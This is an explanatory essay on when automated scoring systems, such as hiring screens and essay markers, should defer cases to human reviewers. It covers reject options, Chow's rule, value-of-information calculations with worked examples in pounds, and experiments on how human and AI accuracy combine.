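# When automated decision systems should defer cases to human review

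## What it means to defer a case

Deferring a case means passing it to a person to decide instead of letting a machine's score settle it. An employer that screens job applications with software may let the software decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a recruiter. An examination board can do the same with essays, sending the doubtful ones to human markers. The usual reason for this arrangement is that there are more cases than the staff can read, but some still need reading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud detection at online shops, where software handles most of the thousands of daily purchases and human analysts review a small fraction of the hardest, perhaps 5%.

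Deciding which cases to defer, and how many, is a problem for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Reviews take time and money, so they can be worthwhile only if the reviewer sometimes makes a better decision than the machine.

### A system with three outputs

Suppose a logistics firm is hiring warehouse supervisors. A program gives each application a score between 0 and 1, which the firm reads as the probability that the applicant would do good work. The simplest way to use the score is to pick one cutoff, such as 0.5, and have the program accept everyone above it and reject everyone below. An applicant who scores 0.46 is then rejected just like one who scores 0.04, although the firm has much weaker grounds for rejecting the first, whose score suggests a nearly even chance of doing good work.

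Two cutoffs give the system a third output. With s for the score, and the cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.6, the rule is:

- s below 0.3: reject
- s from 0.3 to 0.6: defer
- s above 0.6: accept

The applicant who scored 0.46 now goes to a recruiter, who acts as the reviewer, the person who decides a deferred case. She reads his covering letter, which the program does not use, and learns that he spent the unexplained two-year gap on his form running a family haulage business. She accepts him. The program would have rejected him under the single cutoff, so her decision is an override, meaning a reviewer's decision that goes against the automated score. The override shows only that she disagreed with the score. The firm will learn whether her decision was a good one a year later, if at all, from how he does in the job.

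Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 650 score below 0.3 and 150 above 0.6. The program decides those 800 cases, so its coverage is 80%, and the recruiter reads the other 200 files. At fifteen minutes a file, that takes her 50 hours. Widening the middle range lowers coverage and gives her more files to read, while narrowing it lets the program decide more close cases without review. So far the firm has chosen 0.3 and 0.6 arbitrarily. It should instead use the deferral band, the range of scores in which the expected gain from a review exceeds the cost of the review. This range may not be centered on 0.5 or on any other number a manager picks by intuition.

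All of this depends on the score being calibrated, which means that it matches actual frequencies. If the score is calibrated, about 30% of applicants who score 0.3 would do good work. If only 10% would, the lower cutoff is in the wrong place and the recruiter spends hours on applicants who have little chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that the standard rule for withholding a classification gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are right, but loses that property when they contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on remote-sensing images. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful, however. If 30% of all applicants would do well, a program that gives every applicant 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the recruiter choose between them.

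An examination board runs a program that estimates the probability that experienced markers would pass an essay. One student answers a question on the revolutions of 1848 as a dialogue between two Viennese apprentices. The program gives it 0.91, a comfortable pass. But the program was trained on several thousand ordinary essays and no dialogues, so there is very little evidence to support the 0.91.

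*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can withhold a prediction, distinguishes these two situations. The applicant is a candidate for what it calls ambiguity rejection. People with forms like his have different outcomes, and more training data of the same kind would not help, because the form omits the fact that matters. The essay is a candidate for novelty rejection, because it is too unlike the training examples for anyone to rely on the model's output. A pair of cutoffs on the score defers the applicant's case but not the essay. To defer the essay, the board needs something else, such as a filter that compares each new essay with the training examples before the scoring model runs and sends unusual ones to a marker.

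"Deferral" is a safer word than "rejection" for passing a case to a person. In the machine-learning literature, "rejection" means that the model gives no prediction, but in hiring it means turning the applicant down.

### Deferral, advice, appeal and audit

People use "human review" loosely for several arrangements, which differ in who picks the cases a person sees and when that person gets involved. An employer that advertises a human in the loop may be using any of them.

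Showing the score to a person who decides every case is advice rather than deferral. Under this arrangement, the logistics firm's recruiters would read all 1,000 files, each with the score printed at the top. Coverage would be zero, there would be no cutoffs to set, and any saving would have to come from the score helping recruiters read faster or judge better. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of systems that combine people and machines. In "human overseeing", the machine makes a prediction and a person accepts or replaces it. In "learning to abstain", only one of the two makes the prediction, and a separate rule picks which.

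A deferred case can come with advice from the model. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts use the model's score as one piece of evidence among others. Whether to give reviewers the score is a separate choice from whether to defer, but sometimes the model has no useful score to give. Learning to defer, a family of methods that train the selection rule from data, can leave the scoring model useless on the cases that go to people, because the training lets the model specialise in the rest.

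The person who lost starts an appeal after the decision, so appeals miss mistakes made in someone's favor. An accepted applicant who will do the job badly won't appeal, and neither will a student whose weak essay passed. Many people with good grounds don't appeal either, because they have found another job or don't know what went wrong. With deferral, the institution selects the cases before it announces any decision, and it can select them from both sides of the cutoff. If people review cases only on appeal, the system made every initial decision itself, so its coverage was 100%.

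An audit draws cases at random, including those the system was confident about, to find out how often the system goes wrong. Suppose the examination board has markers re-mark 200 essays drawn at random from 10,000 that the program settled, and they disagree with the program on 12. The board can then estimate that the disagreement rate for all 10,000 is about 6%, give or take about three percentage points. Re-marking 200 deferred essays would not provide this estimate, because the rule picked those essays for being difficult. Deferral sensibly directs the markers' time to essays where errors are likely, but it leaves the rest unchecked. A board that defers but never audits therefore has little chance of noticing mistakes among the essays the program settles, which make up most of the total at 80% coverage.

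### Where the third option came from

The idea long predates modern machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn and smudged print as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow's machine has a channel for each character and a rejection channel for print it should not try to identify. The designer can either weight every possible consequence in advance and minimise the expected loss, or fix the share of characters that may be rejected and minimise errors at that rejection rate. An employer today can likewise assign weights to mistakes and reviews, or take the recruiters' hours as given and ask how best to use them.

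Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out an optimum rule, which is to withhold a decision whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate and raises the rejection rate, and the paper shows that the designer can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rate. This is possible because, if the probabilities are calibrated, answers given with a probability of 0.8 are wrong one time in five, so the distribution of confidence across cases determines how many errors to expect.

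At the same time, psychologists were using much the same terms to study how employers choose job applicants. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser argued that a test's value depends on the decision at hand, the employer's strategy, how much the employer cares about each outcome, and the cost of testing. Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, calls the book the first complete application of decision theory and utility theory to personnel selection.

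One of the strategies they analysed has two stages. A 1968 memorandum from the Educational Testing Service, *A Computer Program for the Two Stage Sequential Selection Problem in Which Cost Information is Available*, describes software that solves their equations from the 1965 edition. The program finds two cutting scores on a first test. The employer accepts applicants above the higher score, rejects those below the lower one, and defers the decision on the rest until they have taken a second test. *A Two Stage Decision Approach to the Selection Problem*, from the same organisation, doesn't use costs. Its method needs only the correlations between the tests and job performance and the share of applicants to be hired, and the pass mark it sets on the second test depends on the score on the first.

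In education, a version of deferral appears in mastery testing, which classifies a student as having mastered a subject or not. Lewis and Sheehan (1990) applied decision theory to these tests in *Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test*. Vos, in *A Bayesian procedure in the context of sequential mastery testing*, derives rules for deciding after each question whether to declare the student a master, declare the student a nonmaster, or ask another question. The rules explicitly include a loss for asking another question. Glas, in *Adaptive mastery multistage testing using a multidimensional model*, does the same for tests that present questions in small sets, weighing the loss from giving another set against the expected loss from misclassification.

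The sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 shows the mechanics of deferral best. It takes one observation at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. Weitzman's *Sequential Testing for Selection* adapts it to applicants who answer questions at a computer. After each answer, the computer divides the probability that someone who goes on to succeed would give the answers so far by the probability that someone who goes on to fail would give them. Let α be the tolerated chance of accepting someone who would fail, and β the tolerated chance of rejecting someone who would succeed. The computer accepts the applicant if the ratio rises above (1 − β)/α, rejects the applicant if it falls below β/(1 − α), and otherwise asks another question. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.15, those limits are 17 and about 0.16.

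Weitzman tried this on the records of 960 Navy enlisted men who had taken a 70-question selection test for electronics technicians. The average number of questions needed was between 5 and 19, depending on the settings. Applicants close to the line between success and failure generally need the most questions, and they are the ones whose result a longer test might change.

In personnel selection and mastery testing, the third option leads to another measurement, and the institution still makes the final decision by its own formula. In later machine-learning work, the third option often has a fixed cost. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, mentions the cost of extra medical tests or of routing a telephone call to a customer representative. A human reviewer, however, makes the decision herself, with information the program lacks and with errors of her own. She may also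 be no better than the program on the cases where the program is least certain, so a doubtful score alone is not a sufficient reason to defer. Leitão and colleagues report that Madras and colleagues raised this objection to deferring on confidence alone in 2018.

So the logistics firm has to ask what a review is worth, which is the value of the information the recruiter adds minus the cost of her time. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning it before deciding.

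It also has to ask whether anyone can measure that worth. Roach reports that Cronbach and Gleser themselves regarded estimating costs as the weak point of their approach, and that a reviewer of the field found in 1967 that their book had had little effect on how employers selected people. Benefits are no easier to estimate, because the firm can see how the haulage man works out but not how the applicants it turned down would have done.

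The measure of success can also be incomplete. The firm records whether a supervisor is still employed after a year, but not whether the crew dreads his shifts. Employment after a year is a utility proxy, a recorded measure that stands in for good work.

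## How to calculate what a human review is worth

The logistics firm should send an applicant's file to the recruiter when

(expected payoff of deciding after the review) − (cost of the review) > (expected payoff of the best decision now).

The right-hand side is the payoff of the best decision the firm could make without the review. A review adds no value when the firm would have made the right decision from the score alone.

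*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) works out the general version for managers who can run an experiment, such as testing a sample of purchased parts, before they choose. The manager finds the best act for each possible result and averages the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result. Subtracting the payoff of the best act without the experiment gives the expected value of the sample information. Subtracting the experiment's cost as well gives the "expected net gain of sampling". If the experiment is a recruiter reading a file and the result is her verdict, the expected net gain of sampling is the net value of review.

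Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone can't determine what information is worth (*Information Value Theory*, 1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Claude Shannon's communication theory measures information by probability. If losing all your money in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Someone making a decision also has to consider the consequences.

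*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same subtraction to people working with AI models. It subtracts the best payoff anyone could achieve without a piece of information from the best payoff with it. It also calculates what one party's information adds to the decisions the other party already makes. An employer needs this second calculation because the employer already has the score.

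### Putting everything in one unit

The firm can subtract the cost of a review from its benefit only if it measures both in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. He can measure both the benefit of adopting the drug and the cost of testing it further in patients cured. When a consequence such as a serious administrative nuisance has no obvious price, they suggest asking how much the manager would pay to avoid it.

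Suppose accepting an application now means inviting the applicant to an interview. A recruiter earns £20 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on a file, so a review costs £5. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes £40 of staff time. The firm values interviewing a suitable applicant at £60, net of the interview's cost, and values a rejection at zero.

The £60 is the least certain of these figures, but the firm only needs to estimate the difference between the right decision and the wrong one, not its total profit from a good supervisor. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this difference the opportunity loss, and they note that managers often find it easier to judge than the payoffs. Here the firm forgoes £60 when it rejects a suitable applicant and loses £40 when it advances an unsuitable one.

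Simple subtraction also assumes that each extra pound matters as much as the last. That is reasonable for a firm screening 1,000 applicants, since no single mistake will hurt it much. A small firm choosing its only manager might care more about avoiding a disaster than about the average result. For such cases, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in utility from the most the decision-maker should pay for the information.

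### A worked example

Let p be the applicant's calibrated score, which is his chance of being suitable. Rejecting him is worth 0. Advancing him is worth 60p − 40(1 − p) on average, or 100p − 40. This is positive when p is above 0.4, so a firm with no recruiter should set its single cutoff at 0.4.

Now suppose the recruiter recognises 80% of suitable applicants and 70% of unsuitable ones. She therefore advances 80% of the suitable applicants and, by mistake, 30% of the unsuitable ones. If the firm follows her decisions, its expected payoff before paying her is

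0.8 × 60p − 0.3 × 40(1 − p) = 60p − 12.

After the £5 cost, the payoff is 60p − 17.

For scores below 0.4, the alternative to deferring is to reject, which is worth 0. Deferring is better when 60p − 17 is above 0, which means p is above about 0.283. For scores above 0.4, the alternative is to advance, which is worth 100p − 40. Deferring is better when 60p − 17 exceeds that, which means p is below 0.575. The deferral band runs from about 0.283 to 0.575. The firm's first, arbitrary thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 were close, but it was paying for reviews of applicants between 0.575 and 0.6 that cost more than they gained.

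Of 100 applicants who score 0.4, 40 are suitable and 60 are not. The recruiter says yes to 32 of the suitable applicants and 18 of the unsuitable ones. The probability that an applicant is suitable therefore rises to 32/50, or 0.64, after a yes and falls to 8/50, or 0.16, after a no. These updated probabilities are called posteriors. Advancing the 50 people she approves earns 32 × £60 and loses 18 × £40, which leaves £1,200, or £12 for each of the 100 applicants. Without her, the firm would expect to earn nothing from this group, whether it advanced or rejected them all.

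The same calculation at other scores gives the following results, with money in pounds.

| Score | Posterior after a yes | Posterior after a no | Best payoff now | Payoff from following the recruiter | Gain before cost | Gain after £5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −11 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
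| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 20 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 40 | 36 | −4 | −9 |

The gain peaks at £12 when the score is 0.4, where the firm would otherwise be indifferent between rejecting and advancing. It falls by £6 for every 0.1 below that score but by only £4 for every 0.1 above it, so the band extends further above 0.4 than below.

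If each review took half an hour and cost £10, the band would shrink to between about 0.367 and 0.45. If a review cost more than £12, there would be no band, and the firm should let the program decide every case.

### What a perfect reviewer would be worth

A perfect recruiter would advance every suitable applicant and nobody else, so following her decisions would earn an average of £60 times the score. At a score of 0.4 that is £24, whereas deciding without a review earns nothing on average. The real recruiter, who is right about 80% of suitable applicants and 70% of unsuitable ones, would earn half as much, or £12.

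Howard imagines hiring a clairvoyant who can reveal the truth about an uncertain quantity. The most a clairvoyant would be worth paying is an upper limit on what any real investigation is worth. In the screening example, certainty is worth at most £24, so the firm should refuse a £30 background check for every applicant, however thorough the check.

This limit is useful because the firm can calculate it before it knows anything about its recruiters. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the value of perfect information equals the expected opportunity loss of acting now, and they recommend starting with that figure when deciding how much to investigate. Below the 0.4 cutoff, the firm's possible mistake is rejecting a suitable applicant, so its expected loss is 60p. Above the cutoff, its expected loss is 40(1 − p). If a review costs £5, even a perfect recruiter isn't worth paying for when an applicant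 scores below about 0.083 or above 0.875. The firm can let the program decide those cases straight away and limit any study of its recruiters to the rest.

### Reviews that cannot change the decision

An applicant who scores 0.1 has a 0.23 chance of being suitable even if the recruiter says yes. That is below 0.4, so the firm should reject him either way, and her opinion is worth nothing to it. An applicant who scores 0.8 has a 0.53 chance even if she says no, so the firm should advance him either way. Her verdict can change the best decision only for scores between 0.2 and 0.7, and a free review would be worth having anywhere in that range. *Sequential Decisions* states the basic theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding now if the evidence might change your decision.

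The table, however, shows losses at 0.1 and 0.8 even before subtracting the recruiter's pay. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value of information is never negative, because people can ignore useless information. But a firm that defers a case has to follow the recruiter's decision. At 0.1, most of the people she approves are unsuitable, and the firm interviews them anyway. At 0.8, she rejects good applicants the program would have approved.

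So sending extra cases to a person "to be safe" can make the decisions worse as well as more expensive, even when the recruiter is competent and trying to do what the firm wants. A recruiter with other priorities could do more damage.

Amin and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a person receives an AI recommendation and makes the final decision. The benefit of the recommendation equals the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. For example, a doctor might count the same evidence twice by treating a test result and an AI diagnosis based on that test as independent signs of disease. The benefit therefore can't exceed the value of the information, and it can be negative.

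### Why a doubtful score is not enough

In the example, it would be a mistake to defer the least certain cases, meaning those with scores closest to 0.5. The firm gains £1 by reviewing the applicant at 0.3 but loses £1 by reviewing the one at 0.6, even though 0.6 is closer to 0.5. A no from the recruiter would leave the second applicant at 0.30, which is low enough to reject him, but the review doesn't change the decision often enough, or with enough at stake, to cover its £5 cost.

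Howard gives an example of how little the value of information can depend on the amount of uncertainty. A company is bidding for a contract that could cost it anything from 0 to 1 to carry out, and its competitors' lowest bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise this by only 1/96, while learning the lowest competing bid would raise it by 27/96. The range of possible competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much. This is because the company can control whether it wins if it knows the lowest competing bid, by bidding just below that amount, while knowing its own cost only helps it avoid some unprofitable work.

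Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains added together, so information can be worth more in combination. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough on its own to justify treatment, although the two together might be. Similarly, a recruiter's information may be valuable only when combined with the score.

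A recruiter who is accurate overall can also add nothing to the program's score. Suppose she judges applicants entirely by their years of experience, which the program has already used. In tests on the whole applicant pool, she might well recognise 80% of the suitable applicants and 70% of the unsuitable ones. But among applicants with the same score, her judgement may not help to separate them. If she then approves half of the suitable and half of the unsuitable, following her pays 50p − 20, which is no better than deciding now at a score of 0.4 and worse at every other score, so her review is not worth £5. The 80% and 70% in the worked example therefore have to be her rates among applicants with the same score.

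### When one mistake costs more than the other

The band in the example contains 0.5 only because the two mistakes cost similar amounts. Suppose the supervisors will run a chemical store, where a bad appointment is dangerous, so advancing an unsuitable applicant costs £240 instead of £40. Everything else stays the same.

Advancing an applicant now pays 60p − 240(1 − p), or 300p − 240, so the cutoff rises to 0.8. Following the recruiter's decision pays 120p − 72 before subtracting her £5 cost. The deferral band now runs from about 0.64 to 0.91. An applicant who scores 0.5 is rejected unread, even though he is as likely to be suitable as not, while one who scores 0.9 gets a careful reading.

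This recruiter's review is worth more at 0.9 than at 0.5, though some managers would expect the opposite. At 0.5, even a yes from her raises the applicant's chance only to 0.73, which isn't enough for a job where mistakes do so much harm. At 0.9, a no from her lowers it to 0.72, so her review can prevent a dangerous appointment. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated .05 and .95 with the superstitious awe usually reserved for the number 13, and the same complaint applies to a default cutoff of 0.5.

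### Chow's rule as a special case

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* gives a rule for withholding a decision when the most likely answer isn't likely enough. This rule follows from the same criterion if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

In the examination board example, let p be the probability that an essay deserves to pass. Passing an essay has value K if it deserves to pass and −K if it doesn't, and failing an essay has value 0. Suppose a marker makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the essay deserves to pass. Marking an essay costs cK, so c is the cost of marking as a fraction of the loss from one mistake.

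If the board follows the marker, it expects K(1 − e)p − Ke(1 − p), which simplifies to K(p − e). After paying her, it has K(p − e − c). There are two comparisons to make:

- Against failing the essay now, which pays 0, deferring is better when p > e + c.
- Against passing it now, which pays K(2p − 1), deferring is better when 1 − p > e + c.

Both conditions have to hold, so the board should defer when the smaller of p and 1 − p exceeds e + c. The smaller of p and 1 − p is the chance that the program's best guess is wrong, and e + c is the marker's chance of being wrong plus the cost of asking her.

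If a mistake costs £40, marking an essay costs £4, and the marker is wrong 10% of the time, then the marker's error rate e and the cost ratio c are both 0.1. The board should defer essays that the program scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which are those where the program's answer has a probability below 0.8. The band is always centered on 0.5, and it disappears if e + c reaches 0.5.

Chow's model assigns a fixed cost to rejection and does not model the person who reviews the rejected case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the usual rule, that the classifier abstains when its expected loss exceeds this cost. Highleyman (1962) describes the simple case where every misrecognition has the same cost and every rejection has the same smaller cost. A fixed cost may be good enough for a machine reading smudged print, since a clerk can usually read the character. Bartlett and Wegkamp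 (2008) mention a harder case, tumor diagnosis, where it makes sense to withhold a classification because the consequences are severe and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise. Specialists also make mistakes, and an institution can account for them by writing the cost of rejection as e + c, where e is the expected loss from the reviewer's errors and c is the cost of the review.

### Reviewers who are better at some cases than others

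The simple rule is weak because it uses the same e for every essay. Some essays are probably harder than others for markers, and the same essays may also be hard for the program.

Suppose the marker's error rate is nine tenths of the program's at every score. Where the program has a 5% chance of being wrong, she has a 4.5% chance, and where the program has a 50% chance, she has a 45% chance. If she is wrong on 10% of essays overall, a board that uses this average will set e at 0.1 and defer every essay scored between 0.2 and 0.8, as before. But her error rate is never more than five percentage points below the program's, so when a mistake costs £40, her review saves an average of at most £2 per essay. Each marking costs £4, so the board loses money on every essay it defers and should defer none, even though its marker is more accurate than its program at every score.

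The error is in the opposite direction when a marker is unusually good at some kinds of doubtful essay. The board then needs to compare her error rate on those kinds with the program's, instead of using one threshold for all doubtful essays.

In hiring, too, even a perfectly calibrated score isn't enough to decide which cases to review. Suppose two applicants both score 0.4. The first has sent a detailed work sample, and from files like his the recruiter correctly identifies 95% of suitable applicants and 90% of unsuitable ones. The second has sent only the form, from which she correctly identifies 55% and 50%. Reviewing the first applicant gains £20.40 before the cost of the review, and reviewing the second gains £1.20. If a review costs £5, the firm should review only the first.

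The firm needs only the score to decide now, and it would treat the two applicants identically. To choose whether to defer, it also has to estimate how much a recruiter can learn from each file, using records of her past decisions and how they turned out. If she has time to review only one applicant, she should review the one with the work sample.

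## How to measure what reviewers add

The recruiter's success rates of 80% and 70% in the worked example were assumptions. To estimate what she adds, the logistics firm needs three records for each past applicant: the program's score, her verdict, and whether the applicant turned out to be suitable. Most firms don't know whether the applicants they rejected were suitable. Suppose for now that this firm does, because it once ran a trial in which the recruiter read 600 applications and recorded her verdicts, and the firm then interviewed every applicant regardless of her verdict.

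### Comparing decisions with and without the verdict

The firm needs to know how much better it could decide with the score and the recruiter's verdict together than with the score alone. Guo and colleagues call this difference the agent-complementary information value. For a human verdict added to a machine's score, the formula is

value of the verdict = R(score and verdict) − R(score),

where R is the average payoff from the best possible decisions based on the information in brackets.

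The firm can estimate this from its records in five steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts suitability from the score alone.
2. Fit a second model that predicts suitability from the score and the verdict.
3. For each applicant, find the decision with the higher expected payoff according to the first model, and then according to the second.
4. Work out what each of those decisions would have paid, given how the applicant turned out.
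5. Subtract the first payoff from the second, and average the differences over all applicants.

If there are only three scores and the verdict is yes or no, counts can replace the models. The table shows the trial's results for 200 applicants at each score. Payoffs are in pounds per applicant and exclude the cost of review. As before, interviewing a suitable applicant gains £60 and interviewing an unsuitable one loses £40.

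| Score | Suitable after a yes | Suitable after a no | Best payoff from score alone | Best payoff from score and verdict | Payoff from following the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 of 60 | 10 of 140 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 60 of 90 | 20 of 110 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 100 of 130 | 40 of 70 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| All | 190 of 280 | 70 of 320 | 10 | 15 | 13 |

The recruiter's verdict is worth £5 on average, which is what a review costs, so reviewing every applicant would at best break even. But the verdict is worth £12 for applicants who score 0.4, £3 for those who score 0.2, and nothing for those who score 0.7. The firm should therefore defer only the applicants who score 0.4, gaining £7 on each after paying the recruiter. An institution setting a deferral band has to estimate the verdict's value separately for each range of scores.

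Estimates of what reviewers add are biased upwards when a firm picks the best decisions and measures their payoff on the same applicants. Extra information can then never appear to do harm, so even random verdicts will usually seem to add a little. The firm can avoid this bias by fitting the models on some applicants and calculating the payoffs on others, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

The models also have to be well calibrated. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimate can fall short by at most twice the range of payoffs multiplied by the second model's average calibration error. The firm's payoffs range from −£40 to £60, so with a calibration error of three percentage points, the estimate could be as much as £6 too low, which is more than a review costs. The same researchers estimated the value of one set of chest X-ray data with three kinds of model and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on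 a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

### Testing whether the verdict carries any extra information

Before estimating payoffs, the firm can run a simpler test of whether the recruiter's verdict adds anything to the score. If applicants with the same score are equally likely to be suitable whether she said yes or no, her verdict adds nothing, whatever the payoffs are.

At a score of 0.7, 77% of the applicants the reviewer approved were suitable, compared with 57% of those she turned down. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the firm can shuffle her verdicts among the 200 applicants with that score, recalculate the gap, and repeat many times. Fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would produce a gap of at least 20 points, so she almost certainly notices something that the score leaves out.

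According to Guo and colleagues, a related 2024 framework by Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah brings human decisions into a prediction algorithm for cases that people can tell apart but the algorithm can't.

Passing such a test doesn't make a review worthwhile. The recruiter's verdicts at 0.7 are informative but worth nothing to the firm, because they never change its best decision.

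### Why the information value is an upper bound

R assumes that the firm makes the best use of the reviewer's verdict, but a firm that defers a case has to follow the verdict even when ignoring it would be better. In the trial, the information value at a score of 0.7 was zero, yet following the recruiter there would have lost £6 per applicant compared with interviewing everyone.

The difference would be extreme for a recruiter who was always wrong. At a score of 0.4, her verdicts would be worth £24 per applicant, as much as a perfect recruiter's, because an ideal user would reverse them. But a firm that followed them would lose £24 per applicant. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation of their method, which measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*.

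The firm can still use the information value to rule out reviews. If it is below the cost of a review, the firm shouldn't defer. Otherwise, the firm should look at the payoff from following the recruiter, which it can calculate from the same records.

The bound also covers only the information the firm records. In their chest X-ray study, Guo and colleagues reduced each radiologist's written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". The reports added information to all five AI models in the study, and each model added information to the reports. The estimate left out anything else the radiologists had written. Similarly, a recruiter's yes or no doesn't record how sure she was.

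People can fall far short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After they saw the predictions, their final judgements contained only about 30%, though they could have reached 65% by copying the AI.

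The institution can also fail to send people the right cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 online participants with the AI model GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions. Sending people exactly those questions could have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to about 78%. Using the confidence of the AI and the participants to choose between their answers raised it to only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On a subset of questions where the AI was least confident, unaided people got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7%.

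### Measuring accuracy at each score

The examination board's rule used the same error rate for the marker at every score. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, replace that rate with a function, V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x.

A program deciding alone chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If accuracy is the only goal and reviews are free, the institution should defer when

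V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

The person has to be right more than half the time at a score of 0.5, and more than 90% of the time at 0.9. If a review costs a fraction c of what a mistake costs, the institution should subtract c from V(x) before making the comparison. If one kind of mistake costs more than the other, the institution can measure the average payoff at each score instead of accuracy, which Agarwal and colleagues also allow.

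A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the program, because she could always copy its answer, so V(x) falls below max(x, 1 − x) only when people use the score badly. V(x) therefore reflects the human errors that the information value leaves out.

To predict how well untested policies would work, Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is given. Telling her that the probability is 0.7 must have the same effect as telling her that it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. An institution can then estimate this accuracy, V(x), once, from people who see the program's probabilities, and calculate the accuracy of any rule that automates some cases and shows people more or less about the rest. The assumption can fail if the person and the program rely on the same evidence.

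### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading AI model at the time, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

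The participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But the difference between them and the AI varied widely with the probability the AI gave. When it was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the AI. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI, even though they could see its answer. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and defer the rest to people.

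In September 2024, the researchers tried five policies on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. The table compares the accuracy predicted from the first stage with the accuracy observed.

| Policy | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
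| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points. An error of that size matters because the best policy beat full automation by only 1.6 points. But the large errors were for policies in which people decided everything, and the predictions for the two policies that deferred selectively were within 0.2 points. The worst prediction was for people who never saw the score, who did better than expected. This was probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people, contrary to the assumption behind V(x).

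Showing participants the uncertain scores on deferred cases made almost no difference. Deferral worked in this experiment because the AI and the participants did well on different statements.

An institution should still test its reviewers under the conditions in which they will work. Agarwal and colleagues also predicted accuracy under the three-level policy using data from people who had never seen a score, as earlier methods for dividing cases between people and machines do. For statements at the lowest level, which the AI rated as likely to be false, this method predicted 61% accuracy. Actual accuracy was 73%, as V(x) had predicted.

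### What happens when the AI improves

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer AI model's scores without running another experiment. They did this in the August 2026 version of their paper for GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy under the best deferral policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
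| Share of statements deferred | 45.5% | 13.9% |

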